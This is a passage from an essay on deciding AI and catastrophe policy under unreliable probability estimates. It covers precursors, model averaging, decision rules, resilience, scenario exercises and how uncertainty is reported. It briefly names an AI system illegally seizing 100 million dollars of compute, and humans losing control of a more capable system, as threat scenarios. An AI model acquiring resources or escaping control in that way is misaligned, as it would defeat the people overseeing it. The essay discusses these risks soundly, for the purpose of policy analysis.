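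The essay also argues that nobody can define the event precisely. Some people define an existential catastrophe as a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Humanity might recover from a decline of any length, so any test that gives an answer after a finite time will misclassify some futures. This is a good objection to that definition, but it doesn't apply to "everyone is dead by 2100". Even for the broader definition, the essay proves only that the error can't be zero. The lower limit on the error can halve with each extra bit in the definition, so the unavoidable error may be far too small to affect a decision.

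### Precursors

The essay's suggested remedy is for the two sides to agree in advance on precursors (events that would have to come before the catastrophe) and on how seeing one should change their estimates. The essay's examples of precursors are an AI system illegally acquiring computing resources worth 100 million dollars and, for a pandemic, sustained transmission between people.

Suppose both sides accept that such a theft has a 60 per cent probability by 2030 if the dangerous theories are right and 10 per cent if the safe ones are. Someone who starts with even odds should become 86 per cent confident in the dangerous theories if the theft happens and 31 per cent confident if it doesn't. Precursors can therefore help people choose between the theories, so they needn't rely on their priors forever. But the two sides could still disagree about how often a theft of this kind leads to disaster,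 and they can't test that step in the same way. Precursors also don't help with a catastrophe that might arrive without warning.

### Averaging over models

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks people can act sensibly without settling which framework is right. He calls himself agnostic about the size of existential risk and admits his numbers are more or less made up. He spreads his credence over several ways of estimating the risk, including ones based on humanity's long survival, expert opinion and the arguments about each hazard. Some of these give disturbingly high estimates, and he can't rule them out. He therefore considers any estimate from about 0.1 to 5 per cent this century reasonable, and leans towards 1 per cent.

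Suppose someone has 10 per cent credence in a model on which the risk is 10 per cent, and 90 per cent credence in one on which it is 0.01 per cent. Her overall probability is

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.01% ≈ 1%.

Nearly all of it comes from the gloomy model.

The result therefore depends on who chose the models and the weights. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* objects to what it calls the "nontrivial probability gambit", in which someone gives a challenged claim a modest probability without offering significant new evidence for it. It criticises, for example, Chappell's argument that even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. A defender can reply that the critic also starts from a prior, and that leaving a model out gives it a weight of zero. This reply supports including the gloomy model, but it doesn't justify giving it a weight of 10 per cent.

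Counting models doesn't provide the weights either. One pessimistic model and one optimistic model, weighted equally, give about 5 per cent. If someone splits the pessimistic model into three versions and weights all four models equally, the answer rises to 7.5 per cent, even though the evidence hasn't changed. The weights should be based on evidence, such as each model's successful predictions about smaller or earlier events.

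How much the weights matter depends on the action threshold. The billion-dollar precaution discussed earlier, which halves the risk of a 10-trillion-dollar loss, is worth taking at any probability above 0.02 per cent. The average of these two models exceeds that if the gloomy one gets a weight above about 1 in 1,000, so rejecting the precaution requires being about 99.9 per cent sure that the gloomy model is wrong. If the threshold were 2 per cent, the gloomy model would need a weight of about 20 per cent, and the decision would depend on the disputed weights.

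### Decision rules for a range

People who refuse to weight the models can use other rules. Manski's *Policy in an Uncertain World* lists two alongside expected value. Maximin chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. Minimax regret chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between what you got and the best you could have got. Another rule is to adopt a precaution only if it does more good than harm at every probability in the range.

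The table applies all four to a risk somewhere between 0.01 and 10 per cent, a loss of 10 trillion dollars and a precaution that halves the risk.

| Rule | Most it would pay for the precaution |
| --- | --- |
| Maximin (plan for a 10 per cent risk) | $500 billion |
| Minimax regret | $250 billion |
| Average, with 10 per cent weight on the gloomy model | $50 billion |
| Worthwhile at every probability in the range | $0.5 billion |

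If the precaution costs 1 billion dollars, we would reject it only under the last rule. If it costs 100 billion, we would also reject it under the average, so the choice of rule matters more for expensive measures.

Under maximin, whoever gives the highest credible estimate decides the policy. Its recommendation is also easy to reverse. If critics said that the precaution itself had between no chance and a 6 per cent chance of causing an equally large disaster, maximin would rule out the precaution even at a price of 1 billion dollars. Minimax regret is more moderate because, in this example, it amounts to using the midpoint of the range. But one person with a higher estimate can still move that midpoint, however weak their reasons.

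A rule that a precaution must be worthwhile at every probability protects people from paying to prevent a danger that turns out to be tiny. But doing nothing fails the same test, because at a 10 per cent risk it forgoes a net benefit of 499 billion dollars. The rule produces a decision only if we treat doing nothing as the default, and that preference needs a separate argument.

### Reasons that citizens can accept

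Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A company may act on a forecaster's hunch, but a government that restricts the open release of AI models has to explain to the people who would benefit from them why they must give up that benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a speculative probability is a good enough explanation.

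A government that allows a dangerous activity also owes people an explanation, because some of those it puts at risk never agreed to the risk. They can reasonably reject the belief that the risk is negligible, just as a developer can reject an estimate of 1 per cent. If governments could act only on estimates that everyone accepted, they could neither restrict AI nor reassure the public about it.

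The bridge engineer restricted drivers' freedom based on a 9 per cent credence. She didn't need every driver to share it, because anyone could inspect her reasons and the detour was a minor inconvenience. That seems a better standard for AI policy than universal agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor still have a strong objection to burdensome restrictions, because much of the reasoning behind the estimates is hard to test.

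The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that a measure needs a stronger justification if it responds to predicted rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. It also argues that keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands probably wouldn't work for long, because freely available models are only months behind the best ones, and that enforcement would therefore become more and more intrusive. These burdens belong in C, the cost of a precaution in the threshold formula.

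In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks and say that it must become central. They favour investing in resilience. Examples include helping hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and tracking access to dangerous biological materials. They take AI seriously as a transformative technology and expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

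Resilience does well under the strictest rule in the table because many of these measures would be useful even if AI posed no special danger. DNA screening, for instance, makes it harder to build a biological weapon with or without AI. But resilience costs money, and it reduces some risks more than others. Secure hospitals would help a great deal in a wave of cyberattacks and much less if people lost control of a system more capable than they are. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that resilience requires many agencies to work together, and that the American government hasn't been good at this.

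### Scenario writers and underwriters

All these rules assume that somebody has listed the possible catastrophes. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that AI presents a harder problem than Knight's, because nobody has yet thought of many of the possible harms. They propose pairing people who write detailed disaster scenarios with insurance underwriters, whose job is to put figures on risks.

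The American terrorism insurance programme already does part of this. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The scenario specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

Under the proposal, an agency would write a scenario like this about AI and send it to underwriters. The underwriters would estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do, and would also update their figures for events that have happened. The agency would combine the two sets of estimates into a single expected loss, publish the scenario with the results, and write another. The writers and underwriters would work independently, so nobody would judge the probability of their own scenario.

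Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who skips this exercise will estimate a lower expected loss than one who does it, because she leaves out disasters she hasn't imagined. But they assume that the underwriters' figures are correct on average, and they acknowledge that there is no "reality check" on an imagined disaster. If vivid stories make underwriters overestimate, every new scenario will make the total estimate worse.

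Underwriters can also estimate losses better than probabilities. They know which buildings they insure in Atlanta, and the terrorism exercise mainly requires them to estimate losses. The probability of a bomb at that exact corner and time is practically zero, so the scenario has to represent a class of attacks. If two classes overlap, the total includes the same danger twice.

The scenarios may be more useful than the numbers. A detailed scenario describes how a disaster could happen and at which points someone could prevent it. Officials can use it to look for cheap precautions, and researchers can use it to choose which precursors to watch for.

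### What an estimate should report

*Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that expert knowledge has little practical value unless its recipients know how sound it is. They can't easily correct for the experts' errors themselves. Friedman's *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) notes that scholars disagree even about the direction in which national security officials err. Many political psychologists consider them overconfident, but others think their professional culture makes them too cautious.

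A label such as "low confidence" could mean several things. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, replace it with three statements: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much the estimate might change with further study. Good evidence doesn't guarantee a narrow range of opinion, since climate scientists, for example, may have rigorous models that give different results.

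Friedman and Zeckhauser tested these distinctions on 223 national security professionals at the National War College in Washington. Each read three invented cases, including a hostage rescue in which analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a compound at either 60 or 75 per cent. The researchers randomly varied the probability and the descriptions of the evidence, the disagreement and the scope for learning more, and all of these affected the answers. The prospect that further study would change the estimate affected whether people wanted to wait at least twice as much as it affected any other answer. Survey answers may not match what officials do under pressure, but these suggest that officials can use the extra information.

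So a probability of catastrophe should come with its basis, the range of reasonable opinion, and what would change it. The table gives all three for two estimates from earlier sections.

| | Asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting the Earth in 2032, as of 18 February 2025 | AI causing human extinction by 2100, as of 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 3.1 per cent (NASA) | 3 per cent (median AI expert) |
| Basis | Measured positions and the law of gravity | Mostly argument about a disputed mechanism |
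| Range of reasonable opinion | Narrow: the European Space Agency's figure peaked at 2.8 per cent | Wide: the middle half of the AI experts gave 0.25 to 12 per cent, and the median superforecaster 0.38 |
| What would change it | New observations, almost every night | Precursors that both sides accept; four months of debate changed little |

The two numbers are almost the same, but they call for different responses, because only the astronomers could expect much better evidence within days.

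Forecasters should also state what they assume people will do. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers pointed out that astronomers might put the risk from an asteroid near zero because they expect a space mission to deflect it. Officials who cancelled the mission because of that figure would be making a serious mistake.

People also interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of an AI catastrophe at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that figure was about a thousand times too high for the label. By their standard, a techno-optimist's figure would be about 0.015 per cent, slightly below the threshold for the billion-dollar precaution. An official who knows the threshold can compare it with either figure without deciding which one counts as optimistic.

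Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasts of AI extinction do badly on two of Friedman and Zeckhauser's three measures, the quality of the evidence and the range of opinion. The third, how much new information could change the estimate, matters most to anyone who wants to wait. In autumn 2010 Obama asked for more intelligence on the Abbottabad compound. By the following spring his analysts had no useful ways left to get it, and bin Laden might have left at any time, so Obama ordered the raid. In 2007 President George W. Bush decided not to bomb a suspected Syrian reactor, partly because the reactor was years from producing material for a weapon and analysts could keep studying it.

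People who want to postpone action on AI until the evidence improves should say what evidence they expect and when. If the LessWrong essay is right that no evidence will distinguish between the rival frameworks in time, waiting for it has no value. Governments would then have to use the estimates they already have to judge whether each precaution is worth its cost.
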